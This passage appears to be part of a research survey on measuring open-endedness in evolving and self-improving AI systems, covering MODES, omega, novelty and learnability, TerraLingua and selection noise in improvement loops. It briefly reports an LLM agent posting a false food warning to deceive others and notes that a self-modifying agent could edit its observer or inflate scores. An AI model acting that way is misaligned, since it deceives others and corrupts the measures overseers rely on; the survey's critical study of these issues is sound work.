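Soros had to adapt the measurements, basing change and novelty on new species, defined by colour pattern. Complexity was the number of elements in the controlling network, useful or not. A complexity of 40 in Chromaria would therefore mean something different from a complexity of 40 in Avida.

### Choices behind a MODES score

The length of the filter can determine the result. Both Avida environments have a single niche, so with a long enough filter only one lineage should get through at a time, and change should never exceed 1. In the experiments, change was a little higher in Logic 9 because several lineages could keep pace with one another for a while. Dolson and colleagues call this an unexpected benefit of a short filter; a longer one would have hidden the difference. They also revised the NK data in their preprint to use a filter length consistent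 with the Avida tests, since shorter filters let more components through.

The metrics suit some systems better than others. The persistence filter needs a record of descent, and the removal test needs a measure of fitness and parts that a researcher can take out one at a time. Where a system has no fitness function, Dolson and colleagues suggest using the average number of offspring. López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) claim in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* that some of the metrics make sense only in Avida, but the NK tests contradict this.

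"The MODES Toolbox" argues that attempts to sort systems into open-ended and not open-ended have mostly been unproductive, and it treats open-endedness as a matter of degree. This approach makes it easier to study the effect of one change at a time. It doesn't produce a ranking of systems, because the four metrics can move in different directions, as they did at the high mutation rate, and MODES has no rule for combining them.

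### Hintze's paths on a grid

A more basic objection is that a system can meet the usual requirements for open-endedness and still do nothing interesting. Hintze built such a system to show this in *Open-Endedness for the Sake of Open-Endedness* (2019). *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (Taylor, 2020) describes how it works.

Each agent starts at the centre of a grid and follows its genome, a list of moves (right, left or forward), in order. It earns points for every square it crosses, but a square is worth less if many other agents cross it too, so agents that take new paths have an advantage. The agents have no other effect on one another.

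Hintze measured complexity as the size of each genome after compression with Zlib, and diversity as the average Levenshtein distance between genomes picked at random, one from each run. Levenshtein distance is the number of single-symbol edits needed to turn one sequence into another. Complexity grew exponentially, and diversity also kept rising.

Researchers have proposed many lists of requirements for open-ended evolution, and *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) collects several. Maley's 1999 list requires selection, unbounded diversity during the system's growth phase, continuing new adaptive activity, and niches that arise within the system. Taylor's *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) includes a medium that allows a practically unlimited diversity of individuals and interactions. Hintze claimed that the grid model satisfied every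 requirement listed in several such publications, including Taylor's. The claim has some appeal because selection favours new paths, rarely visited squares act as niches, and the agents determine which squares those are.

Yet the agents only walk different paths. Packard and colleagues call the resulting diversity trivial because the new entities are "statistically very much the same". Hintze concluded that the existing definitions were too weak and that researchers should work on better definitions of complexity and diversity instead of pursuing open-endedness for its own sake.

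Hintze's two measures would also give noise high scores, because a long random list of moves is hard to compress and two such lists are far apart. MODES might not do much better. If a move leads to rarely visited squares, removing it lowers the agent's score, so the removal test would count the move as informative, and longer paths would appear more complex.

An even simpler system meets one formal definition of open-endedness. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) first defines a system as open-ended if every state is eventually followed by a more complex one. A program that prints all strings in order, with no organisms or selection, meets this definition for a class of complexity measures, because it eventually reaches strings more complex than any before. The paper then defines a stronger version, in which complexity also must not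 drop significantly.

### Taylor's reply

Taylor welcomes more precise definitions but rejects Hintze's conclusion that they should replace the study of open-endedness. Reaching a set level of complexity is a different goal from continuing to innovate. Tierra, the world of self-copying programs, produced complex and varied organisms early on but then stopped producing significant innovations. According to Taylor, researchers began studying open-endedness because of this failure.

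Taylor also disputes, as a side point, that the grid model meets the 2015 requirements. The main argument concerns two processes that an open-ended system needs. The system must keep exploring the forms and behaviours available to it, and it must discover forms that open up a larger space of possibilities. Taylor distinguishes exploratory novelty, which stays within the existing space, from expansive and transformational novelty, which involve more fundamental innovations.

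Hintze's model allows only exploration. An evolving system has to build an organism from its genome, evaluate it and reproduce it with variation. Hintze's code fixes how genomes become paths, how they mutate and the formula for awarding points. Agents have a reason to keep exploring only because the positions of the other agents change the formula's results. They cannot acquire a new kind of action, because each gene means right, left or forward, and no combination of genes can mean anything else. Taylor contrasts this with agents that evolve in simulated physical worlds, where a gene's effect also depends on the laws of that world.

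This convincingly explains the grid model's limits. An agent that writes code is less limited, because a new function can do things that no single line can, but the agent may still spend an entire run rewording one prompt. Taylor's framework is more useful for identifying what a system could produce than for measuring what it has produced.

Researchers also have to decide where the existing space ends. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* describes a definition by Banzhaf and colleagues that makes this decision explicit through a model of the system, which the researcher writes. New instances of types already in the model are variation, new types that require a change to the model are innovation, and novelty that requires new concepts for describing the system is transformation. Continual variation alone does not count as open-ended. The classification is clear once the model exists,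 but two researchers could write different models of the same agent and disagree about whether a new tool is variation or innovation. Researchers dispute whether any fixed measure could settle such cases.

### Sequences that do not repeat

Another approach tests whether a system's history repeats, rather than judging each novelty individually. Within six steps, a deterministic system with six possible states must return to a state it has already visited, and the same rule then leads it along the same path. This limit on how long it can run without repeating is the Poincaré recurrence time. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016) uses it to define open-endedness for a finite system that interacts with an environment.

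Their definition has two parts. Evolution is unbounded if the sequence of the system's states, or of the rules it follows, runs without repeating for longer than the recurrence time of an isolated system of the same size. It is innovative if no isolated system with a fixed rule could have produced the sequence of states. In one of their examples, a system with six states moves from 3 to 5, 6, 4 and 1, then cycles through 5, 6, 4 and 1 forever. The system switches between two rules, and neither alone would produce all of these moves, so the sequence is innovative, but it repeats too soon to be unbounded.

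Adams and colleagues tested the definitions on elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells with values of 0 or 1, and a rule determines a cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 rules, each of which consists of eight bits, one for each possible group of three cells. A row of w cells has 2^w states, so its recurrence time is 2^w. The researchers let the rule of a small row, the "organism", change in three ways:

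- In the self-referring version, the organism's rule depends on its previous rule, its own state and the state of a second row, the environment. A rule bit flips if its group of three cells is at least as frequent in the organism as in the environment.
- In the driven version, the eight cells of the environment directly spell out the organism's next rule.
- In the random version, each bit of the rule flips with a probability of 50% at every step.

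The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that met both parts of the definition. The self-referring version appears twice, once with an environment as wide as the organism and once with an environment 2.5 times as wide.

| Cells in organism | Self-referring, equal environment | Self-referring, larger environment | Driven | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 9.65 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
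| 5 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 5.82 | 0.27 | 0.0052 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.70 | 0.00047 |

No isolated automaton passed. Some automata with random rules did, although the random version always ended up alternating between all zeros and all ones. Adams and colleagues favour the self-referring version because a larger environment made passes more common and the pass rate fell less as organisms grew. The experiment is a good comparison of ways to avoid repetition, but it doesn't measure usefulness, since the organisms have no task and no fitness.

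Innovation alone is a weak requirement, which more than 99% of the driven and random runs met. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that this may make innovation seem trivial, but argue that it matters more for large systems, whose recurrence times are too long to observe. A row of 100 cells, for example, has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ states. As a proxy for unbounded evolution in such systems, they propose the number of rule changes divided by 2^w. This value rose almost in proportion to the recurrence time in the self-referring and driven versions. However, a self-modifying agent could raise a count like this by editing itself more often, whether or not the edits helped.

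### The omega measure

López-Díaz and colleagues wanted a measure that rewards new patterns only if they last. They studied random Boolean networks, in which each node is on or off and a randomly chosen rule updates it based on the states of a few other nodes. Biologists use these networks as simple models of gene regulation. A network with fixed rules eventually settles into an attractor, which is either a single state or a repeating cycle of states. In the biological models, an attractor often represents a type of cell.

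Their measure, omega, looks for recurrent episodes in a run of T steps. An episode begins when the network returns to a state it has visited before. The number of steps since the first visit to that state is the cycle length, k. The episode lasts until the network reaches a state it has never visited, and its duration is the dwell time, d. Omega adds up the products for all episodes:

Ω(T) = (1 / T²) × Σ dⱼkⱼ

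Suppose that in 1,000 steps a network spends 400 in a cycle of 50 states and 500 in a cycle of 80. Omega is (400 × 50 + 500 × 80) / 1,000², or 0.06. If the network instead settles into a single state for 900 steps, omega is 0.0009. If it jumps to a new random state at every step, and each state counts as a cycle of length 1 that lasts one step, omega is 0.001. Omega is therefore low for both stagnation and noise, and in both cases it approaches zero as runs get longer.

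However, omega can also give long cycles a high score. Suppose a network immediately enters a cycle of 400 states in a run of 1,000 steps. It visits new states for 400 steps and repeats them for the other 600, so its omega is 400 × 600 / 1,000², or 0.24, four times the score of the network that found two patterns. The score would fall towards zero in a longer run, but so would the score of any system with a fixed, finite set of states, because omega cannot exceed 2^N / T. López-Díaz and colleagues therefore present omega as a diagnostic for a chosen period of observation. In their tests on cellular automata, two simple rules also scored highly because they return to exactly the same state after long periods.

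The main experiments simulated networks of 100 nodes for a million steps, with 1,000 networks at each level of connectivity. Ordinary networks and networks whose rules mutated at random scored near zero, although Adams and colleagues' random version nearly always counted as innovative. Networks that occasionally switched between sets of rules scored highest at low and medium connectivity when the wiring was regular and all nodes updated simultaneously. Their advantage disappeared when the wiring was uneven and nodes updated at random times.

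Omega is therefore better than non-repetition alone at excluding noise, but it does not measure what the recurring patterns do. López-Díaz and colleagues say that it cannot determine whether the patterns are adaptive or meaningful. To separate adaptive novelty from mere novelty, they suggest combining omega with a measure of fitness or task performance. The result also depends on which variables the researcher records. If the record omits a variable that is still changing, two different states can look identical, and the system appears to repeat.

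## Measures that depend on an observer

Every measure described so far requires a researcher to decide in advance what to count or record. In *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness* (2024), Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham argue that no list of measures fixed beforehand is enough, because a system that keeps producing new kinds of thing will eventually produce one that the list misses. For example, someone who counts only an agent's tools will not notice when the agent starts dividing its work among copies of itself.

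Their evidence comes from Stringmol, an artificial chemistry whose molecules are short programs. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* describes how it works. Each molecule is a string of instructions, and no ordering of the instructions can cause a crash. Two strings bind with a probability that depends on their sequences, and the program they encode then runs over both. Researchers start the system with hand-written replicators, each of which binds to another string, copies it one character at a time and releases the copy. Copying occasionally changes, adds or drops a character, and as these errors build up, the outcome of a reaction can come to depend on the code of both strings.

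A system of strings that copy one another is open to parasites, which are copied but copy nothing in return. *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stepney and Hickinbotham observed an arms race with parasites in a spatial version of Stringmol, and a range of innovations that countered them. They first applied general measures, mainly a version of evolutionary activity that tries to exclude neutral change. They then built further measures to analyse particular innovations, and concluded that any study of open-endedness will need both steps. An activity count alone would not show that a string succeeded because it resisted parasites.

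In *Innovation, Variation, and Emergence in an Automata Chemistry* (2020), Stepney and Hickinbotham used a definition of novelty that depends on the researcher's model of the system, like the one in *Defining and simulating open-ended novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016). They found that the automata chemistry Stringmol could exploit some of its novelties, while others were visible only to an outside observer. Even basic terms needed work, and in *What is a Parasite?* (2021) they had to define the relevant properties of reactions and networks for this chemistry.

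The parasite case is good evidence that general measures can miss something important, but one system doesn't show that every list of measures must fail. The remedy also brings back the problem of tests written after the fact, so a researcher would have to settle each new measure before applying it to fresh runs.

López-Díaz and colleagues adopt Stepney and Hickinbotham's advice to study the mechanisms behind open-endedness, not just quantify it. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) explicitly disagree with Stepney and Hickinbotham and argue that quantifying open-endedness is both possible and important. Stepney and Hickinbotham also use many measures, so the real difference is that Hughes and colleagues fix an observer who learns and leave open what the observer will see.

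### Novelty and learnability

Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended for a particular observer if and only if its sequence of artifacts is both novel and learnable to that observer. An artifact can be anything the system produces, such as an aircraft design, a theorem or a version of an agent. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer has a statistical model that predicts later ones. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how badly that model predicts artifact T, and E is the average over any randomness in the artifacts. A researcher could estimate this average by observing identical copies of the system.

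Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

The novelty condition requires that, for an observer with fixed knowledge, every future artifact is eventually followed by a less predictable one. Under the learnability condition, seeing more of the history must improve the observer's prediction of any given future artifact.

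The table below illustrates the two conditions with invented figures. Each cell lists an observer's expected losses on artifacts 4, 5 and 6, in that order. Novelty requires the losses within a cell to rise eventually, and learnability requires losses to fall from one row to the next.

| Artifacts seen | White noise | Repeating pattern | Random channels | Growing mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
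| 1 | 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 6, 8 |
| 2 | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 3, 5 | 4, 5, 7 |
| 3 | 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 3, 5 | 2, 4, 6 |

The standard test case is white noise, usually a television showing only static. The observer gradually learns how often each brightness occurs, so the losses fall from row to row. Hughes and colleagues say that the static stops being novel once the observer's model has converged. But under the formula it is not novel even at the start, because every frame comes from the same distribution and a fixed model therefore has the same expected loss on all of them.

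A repeating pattern also fails, because it stops surprising the observer. Once they have worked out the cycle, their loss is zero on every later artifact.

Now suppose someone keeps switching the television to a new channel, and each channel has its own arbitrary distribution. This system can be novel, because the observer may find each channel less predictable than the last, but it isn't learnable, because the old channels carry no information about the next one.

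A growing body of mathematics can pass both tests, depending on the kind of mathematics. Someone who has learned only arithmetic will find a theorem in calculus hard to predict and one in differential geometry harder still. But the subject is connected, so a reader who knows what a derivative is will find the chain rule easier to follow. A program that printed endless sums would also add true statements, but an observer who had learned to add would find none of them novel.

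Taken literally, the learnability condition requires every additional artifact to improve the prediction of every later one. A single exact duplicate, from which the observer learns nothing, would therefore disqualify all of mathematics. A system can satisfy the novelty condition with surprises that barely grow, since losses of 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on keep rising without ever reaching 2. Anyone applying the definition to a real run would have to treat both conditions as trends and specify how large a change counts.

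The formulas have no term for whether an artifact is interesting. Hughes and colleagues capture this in the loss function, because the features the observer tries to predict are by definition the ones the observer finds interesting. They require the observer to fix the loss in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the system's artifacts, invent a novel and learnable sequence, and credit the system with it. A self-modifying agent that can edit its observer could produce the same false result.

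### How the verdict changes with the observer

Hughes and colleagues use a system that designs aircraft to illustrate how an observer's skill matters. A mouse may find every design new but can't learn the principles behind them. A student of aerospace engineering finds the same designs surprising and learns from them, so the system is open-ended for the student. An alien with vast knowledge of aircraft would easily understand the same designs but may find nothing new in them.

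The observer's memory also matters. Someone who reads Wikipedia articles in order of increasing difficulty will keep finding new material that earlier articles help to explain, but will eventually start to forget. A reader who has forgotten the definition of a derivative finds the chain rule harder, so a longer history no longer guarantees better predictions, and learnability fails. A reader who has a better memory, or who can compress what they have learned, gets further. In a narrow subject such as elliptic curve cryptography, the reader may instead run out of articles, in which case novelty fails.

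The definition also allows for a time horizon, so a system can be open-ended for a month without being open-ended indefinitely. Hughes and colleagues' example is AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. Observers trying to predict its abilities would have kept seeing new ones for about a month of training. Novelty then began to level off because the range of tasks and the size of the agent's neural network were both limited.

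A finding of open-endedness therefore depends partly on the observer. Two laboratories may both report "open-ended" agents even if the agents behave differently or the observers differ in ability. Hughes and colleagues give humans priority among observers because they want systems whose products people can value and understand. They also point out that a superhuman system with a larger memory might still judge itself open-ended long after humans can no longer follow it.

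### Counting challenges that agents later solve

Some measures use the agents as the observer. Enhanced POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues presented in 2020, generates obstacle courses for simulated walkers and trains the walkers to cross them. It measures progress with ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A new course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the agents the system has produced so far and an agent later solves it.

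Suppose the system generates ten courses. Existing agents can already cross three, and two are so hard that no agent makes any progress. Agents eventually solve four of the other five, so ANNECS rises by 4. The count resembles novelty plus learnability because it excludes both courses that agents have already mastered and impossible ones.

ANNECS is much easier to compute than the losses of an ideal observer, and it ties novelty to something that an agent can do. But a slightly steeper slope adds as much to the count as a new kind of obstacle, and the count depends on where the researchers set the limits for "too easy", "too hard" and "solved". It also can't fall, so it doesn't show whether the latest agents can no longer cross earlier courses. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated societies, raises the more general objection that POET still optimises an objective its designers specified,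 namely completing the course.

### Information that an agent needs in order to do better

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, think novelty and learnability leave out the most important thing, which is whether the agent gets better at its task. An agent could keep producing behaviour that an observer finds new and can learn from, yet never improve. Their definition is therefore based on useful information, meaning information the agent needs to earn more reward.

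They work with bandits, a simple class of problems whose name comes from slot machines. At each step, the agent picks an action and receives a noisy reward. An unknown quantity θ determines the average reward r̄(a) of each action a. The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ is the smallest amount of information about θ that an agent needs in order to choose actions that earn ρ on average:

B(ρ) = inf I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing an action A with E[r̄(A)] ≥ ρ

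Here I(θ; A) is the mutual information between θ and the chosen action, which is zero if the agent picks without knowing anything about θ. Zhu and Van Roy convert the expected reward at each step into its bit-equivalent and average over the run:

B̄(T) = (1/T) × Σ B(E[R at step t]), summed over the T steps

An environment is open-ended if some agent can make B̄(T) grow at least in proportion to T. An agent that does this achieves open-ended learning.

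Most familiar bandit problems fail this test. With eight slot machines, the agent only has to know which machine to play, which takes at most log 8, or about 2.08 nats (3 bits). If each machine pays a fixed amount between 0 and 1, a single pull reveals a number with infinitely many digits, and so infinite information, but the useful information is still at most 3 bits. Even an infinite number of machines doesn't help if their average payoffs are independent and identically distributed. The average bit-equivalent after T steps is then at most log T, which is 6.9 nats after a thousand steps and only 13.8 after a million.

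Zhu and Van Roy also construct an environment that passes, the "insatiable linear bandit". It amounts to an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1. The agent may turn on any finite number of switches, and its reward is the sum of their values plus noise. Only about 16% of switches have a positive value, so turning on switches at random lowers the reward on average. The agent can always earn more, but only by finding more switches with positive values.

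Thompson sampling is a standard method in which the agent draws one guess about θ from its current beliefs and acts as if the guess were true. It fails here because every guess makes infinitely many switches look worth turning on, so there is no best action. Methods that consider only a fixed number of switches also fail, because they run out of useful information. A modified form of Thompson sampling succeeds.

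In one of their variants, the reward is always 0 or 1, and the sum of the switches sets the probability of a 1. The environment is still open-ended because, although the expected score can never exceed 100%, getting closer to 100% keeps requiring more knowledge. A ceiling on a benchmark score therefore doesn't by itself rule out open-ended learning, but the gains that reflect it become smaller and harder to detect.

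This definition implicitly depends on an observer through θ. Zhu and Van Roy treat θ as random because the agent's designer is initially uncertain about it, and a designer who already knew every switch would need no further information. Applying the formula to a coding agent would require a probability distribution over everything the designer doesn't know about programming tasks. For now, the formula is a way to reason about what open-ended learning would require, but nobody can calculate its value from a real agent's log.

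### Language models as observers

A language model can judge artifacts that no formula covers, and it can read far more of them than a person can. OMNI, a framework from 2023, uses one as a "model of interestingness" because learnable tasks may be dull. An agent could keep making progress by stacking five blocks, then six, then seven, long after a person watching had lost interest. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) summarise the reasoning behind OMNI, which is that language models have absorbed human notions of what is new and worthwhile by learning from large amounts of human text. They add that the approach has worked in practice.

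OMNI's judge guides what the agents do next. It is therefore part of the evaluator, and its rating that a run stayed interesting is a development signal. An agent in such a loop could come to produce whatever the judge rates as interesting. *TerraLingua* keeps its observer out of the loop. An "AI Anthropologist", made up of two Claude models, reads the logs afterwards. The agents have no information about how it evaluates them, and nothing it writes affects them.

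The agents live on a 50 × 50 grid whose edges wrap around. Each run starts with 20 agents and lasts up to 3,000 steps. A language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, chooses each agent's actions. Agents need food, can share or steal energy, and die after at most 100 steps. They can reproduce, and their offspring inherit slightly altered personality traits. They can also leave text artifacts on the grid for others to read, edit, carry or destroy. The model's weights never change, so anything that accumulates across generations must accumulate outside the model, mostly in these texts.

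The Anthropologist tags events in the logs of individual agents and groups, then checks its tags against the logs. It rates each new artifact's novelty from 0 to 5 relative to everything already in that run, and the researchers average five such ratings. It also infers which earlier artifacts influenced each new one, producing a family tree. The researchers developed the tags and rating scales by exploring early runs, then fixed them for the rest. This partly addresses Stepney and Hickinbotham's concern without letting the measures change with every result.

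### What TerraLingua found

The researchers compared eight conditions, with five runs of each. In the basic condition, Core, food was scarce and agents received little guidance. Creative added an instruction to be creative and innovative. In Inert, agents could write artifacts but never see them again. Abundance provided plenty of food and let agents see their last 20 steps instead of one.

| Condition | Average length of run (steps) | Artifacts per agent | Artifacts rated highly novel | Complexity of artifacts |
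|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 1,671 | 5.31 | 0.21% | 0.68 |
| Creative | 108 | 9.62 | 0.19% | 0.73 |
| Inert | 2,251 | 3.29 | 0.12% | 0.60 |
| Abundance | 419 | 3.70 | 1.06% | 0.63 |

The complexity score is based on vocabulary, sentence structure, compressibility and how predictable the text is to a language model, so it doesn't depend on the Anthropologist's judgement. The agents in Creative wrote the most but neglected food and reproduction, and their populations soon died out. When the researchers gave agents a longer memory and changed nothing else, runs averaged 755 steps, less than half as long as in Core.

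In Core, agents built on one another's texts. One series began with notes about first meetings and offers to collaborate, and grew into an energy-sharing protocol and a master plan that drew on other agents' maps of the food. Late in one run, some agents issued orders to report to a command hub, and others responded with manifestos for freedom. Across runs, about 41% of the agents in a community read its artifacts, compared with 6% of agents outside it. In one case of deception, an agent posted a false warning that the south had little food, and recorded that it did so to keep other agents out of its way. Open conflict was rare, which *TerraLingua* attributes to the cooperative habits that language models acquire in training.

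The study's most useful result for measurement is that its indicators ranked Abundance and Core differently. Abundance had five times Core's share of highly novel artifacts, but its texts were simpler and its lines of descent were shorter. The longest chain of influence averaged 102 artifacts in Abundance and 175 in Core. *TerraLingua* concludes that the extra novelty in Abundance was mostly noise and that open-endedness requires persistence, lineage depth and rising complexity as well as novelty.

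The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it first appears, though the conclusion is reasonable in principle. Core's runs lasted four times as long as Abundance's, which gave its chains more time to grow. Per step, Abundance's chains lengthened more than twice as fast. Run length can also distort the novelty ratings, because an artifact has fewer predecessors to resemble early in a run. For example, the note "Hello, I'm alive!" received the maximum score of 5 at step 0. Short runs can't fully explain Abundance's high share, since Creative's runs were even shorter and its share was low. Comparing the runs at equal numbers of steps or artifacts would help settle the matter.

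Inert provides a partial check on the observer. Its agents couldn't see earlier artifacts, and the Anthropologist found only shallow lines of descent there. A judge that saw influence everywhere would have found deep ones. The check is partial because the Anthropologist also reads what each author could see, so it had direct evidence that these authors hadn't seen any artifacts.

### Borrowed taste

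Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that a judge like OMNI's in effect predicts what a human would want to learn next. Humans and AI systems learn in different ways and start from different knowledge, so what helps a human progress may not help an AI system. They also doubt that a language model can tell a promising direction from a dead end in areas where humans have not yet developed intuitions. If they are right, the judge is least reliable in those areas, which are also where an open-ended system would matter most.

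Some of the Anthropologist's ratings are consistent with this worry. An agent's farewell, which began "Final breath: The journey was short", scored 4.2 at step 208, while a reminder to note hazards when updating the shared food log scored 0.4. Human readers would probably also find the farewell more striking, but agents in this world often die, and the reminder adds to a record that others use. The scores aren't mistakes, because the ratings measure novelty and not usefulness, but they show that what a judge finds distinctive can be far from what matters to the agents. Averaging five ratings from the same model reduces random variation but doesn't remove any consistent preference, and a second model may share that preference.

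Herrmann and Schmidhuber instead ask how much more the system itself could learn from an object. They treat everything the system has learned as a compressed file and add the new object to it. If the object is random, it only makes the file longer. If it has a pattern of its own, the system can compress that part. The most interesting objects reveal a shorter description of what the system already knew, or become much shorter to describe using that knowledge. They then look at how the shortest description found so far shrinks with more computing time, and try to predict whether it will shrink further. In their analysis, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. Experiments on three simple models of computation support this.

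This would make the measure independent of human taste, but the observer would now be the system under study. An agent that rewrites itself also rewrites its compressor, and compressing its own experience better needn't make it better at any task people care about.

The defence of language-model judges is that every observer has limits. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, novelty exists only relative to an observer, so there is no neutral judge to compare a language model with. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty in research on computer creativity, where judgements of novelty, value and surprise depend on the judge, the thing judged and the context. Neither that field nor open-endedness research has agreed on standard measures.

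This is a good answer to anyone who demands a perfect observer, but it doesn't excuse a known bias. A researcher who suspects that a judge undervalues unfamiliar ideas can look for evidence that doesn't depend on the judge's taste. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It played moves that human professionals would have considered unlikely, and it beat the best of them. Those wins showed that the experts' sense of a good move was wrong in those positions. The societies in *TerraLingua* have no comparable result, apart from survival, that could show an observer to be wrong.

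## Selection noise, drift and repetition in the record of a run

A benchmark scores every version of a coding agent, so the results can show an observer to be wrong. But the scores depend partly on luck. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. A loop that keeps the version with the highest score tends to keep a lucky one, so the recorded scores can rise steadily even when the agent hasn't improved and no one has cheated.

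### Progress from noise alone

Chen and colleagues calculate the size of this effect in the simplest case. A loop scores its starting agent and then a series of proposed changes on a fixed set of tasks. Any proposal that scores higher than the current agent replaces it. No proposal is actually better or worse than the starting agent, so every difference between scores is noise.

The current agent is then always the one with the highest score so far. Proposal number i takes over only if its score is the highest of the i + 1 scores up to that point, including the starting agent's. Each of those scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance is 1/(i + 1). With 99 proposals, the expected number of acceptances is

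1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The reported gain is the final agent's score minus the starting agent's. The final score is the highest of 100 draws from one distribution. If the noise is normally distributed, the highest draw is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, while the starting score is on average at the mean. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 points therefore produces an average reported gain of about 7.5 points. An agent that really solves 30% of its tasks would appear to have climbed to 37.5% through four successive improvements, although its expected gain in an independent audit would be zero.

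| Proposals | Expected acceptances | Gain in standard deviations | Gain with 3-point noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.9 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 99 | 4.2 | 2.51 | 7.5 |
| 999 | 6.5 | 3.24 | 9.7 |

Nearly half of the 4.2 acceptances come from the first nine proposals. The curve therefore rises quickly and then flattens, as it would under real improvement with diminishing returns. The false gain depends on the total number of versions the loop scores, so ten rounds of ten proposals inflate the result as much as a hundred rounds of one.

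Noise of 3 points is realistic. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on a version of SWE-bench. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output least random. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents try to make programs faster, eight agents each attempted every task three times. The standard deviation of their overall scores ranged from 0.6 to 3.9 points, and one agent scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%. The ranking barely changed because the gaps between most agents were larger than this noise, but successive versions of a single agent usually score much closer together.

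The calculation relies on the strong assumptions that errors are independent and identically distributed and that the loop accepts any higher score, however small the margin. In a real loop, every version faces the same tasks, so their errors are partly shared. If the tasks happen to be easy, all the scores are too high by the same amount, which doesn't affect which version is selected. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the null loop would never accept a proposal. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the null loop as a reference point and not as a bound on what real loops do. The audited gain of zero also assumes that the grader doesn't favour the kind of output the loop selected.

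Real loops show the effect. Chen and colleagues cite Athanor, a system that runs experiments on training language models. Its researchers re-evaluated 23 of its best candidates, and for 19 of them the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. If selection had no effect, this should have happened for about half of them.

The assumption that no proposal is better is deliberately extreme. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* relaxes it by simulating the Darwin Gödel Machine with edits whose average effect is zero but whose individual effects vary, so some help and others harm. The median best score in the simulated runs was 51%, and the actual system reached 50%. The simulation takes its noise level and the spread of its edits' effects from the logs of the same actual runs, so the match shows only that selection among undirected edits could have been enough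 to produce the actual score. Many of the gains from such selection would be real, unlike those of the null loop. A researcher needs a comparison run to find out whether the improver contributes anything beyond random variation.

### Null controls

A null control runs the same loop on the same budget but removes or scrambles the information that is supposed to make the loop work. Chen and colleagues found a null control in only 17 of 90 studies in their census.

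The most direct control uses only proposed changes that can't help, such as rewording a comment in the code, so any rise in the development score comes from selection. This measures the false gain without assuming anything about the shape of the noise. It may still underestimate the false gain in a real run, because the scores of versions that behave identically can differ only by the luck of each run. A version that behaves differently may also happen to suit the particular tasks in the test, and running it again on those tasks would not reveal that.

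Shuffling feedback tests whether its content matters. *MetaShare* (Bhutani, Gupta et al., 2026) describes a system whose agents share short descriptions of past changes, with a record of whether each change raised or lowered the score. Before proposing a new change, an agent receives up to five successes to adapt and five failures to avoid. In the control, the researchers shuffled the failure descriptions among the records. The prompt kept its length and layout, but the warnings no longer matched the changes that had failed. Bhutani and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from matching each change to its outcome, not from the extra text.

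A loop with shuffled feedback can still improve, because a sensible edit may help even when the feedback that prompted it was shuffled. Its gain therefore indicates how much the loop achieves without accurate feedback, and is not an estimate of the false gain. Researchers should compare its audited scores with those of the loop that receives the real feedback.

Beating a shuffled control doesn't show that the feedback did any good, either. *MMLA-RSI* (2026) separates these questions with four runs. The feedback is either real or shuffled ("sham"), and afterwards the agent either keeps what it learned or resets to its earlier state. L is the agent's loss on later tasks, so lower is better:

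G = L(real, reset) − L(real, keep)

D = G − [L(sham, reset) − L(sham, keep)]

G measures whether keeping what the agent learned from real feedback helps, and D measures how much of that benefit depends on the feedback being matched to the right items. Suppose the loss is 0.45 after either reset, 0.50 if the agent keeps what it learned from real feedback, and 0.60 if it keeps what it learned from shuffled feedback. D is then 0.10 even though G is −0.05, because real feedback raised the loss less than shuffled feedback did. In both cases, the agent would have had a lower loss if it had discarded what it learned.

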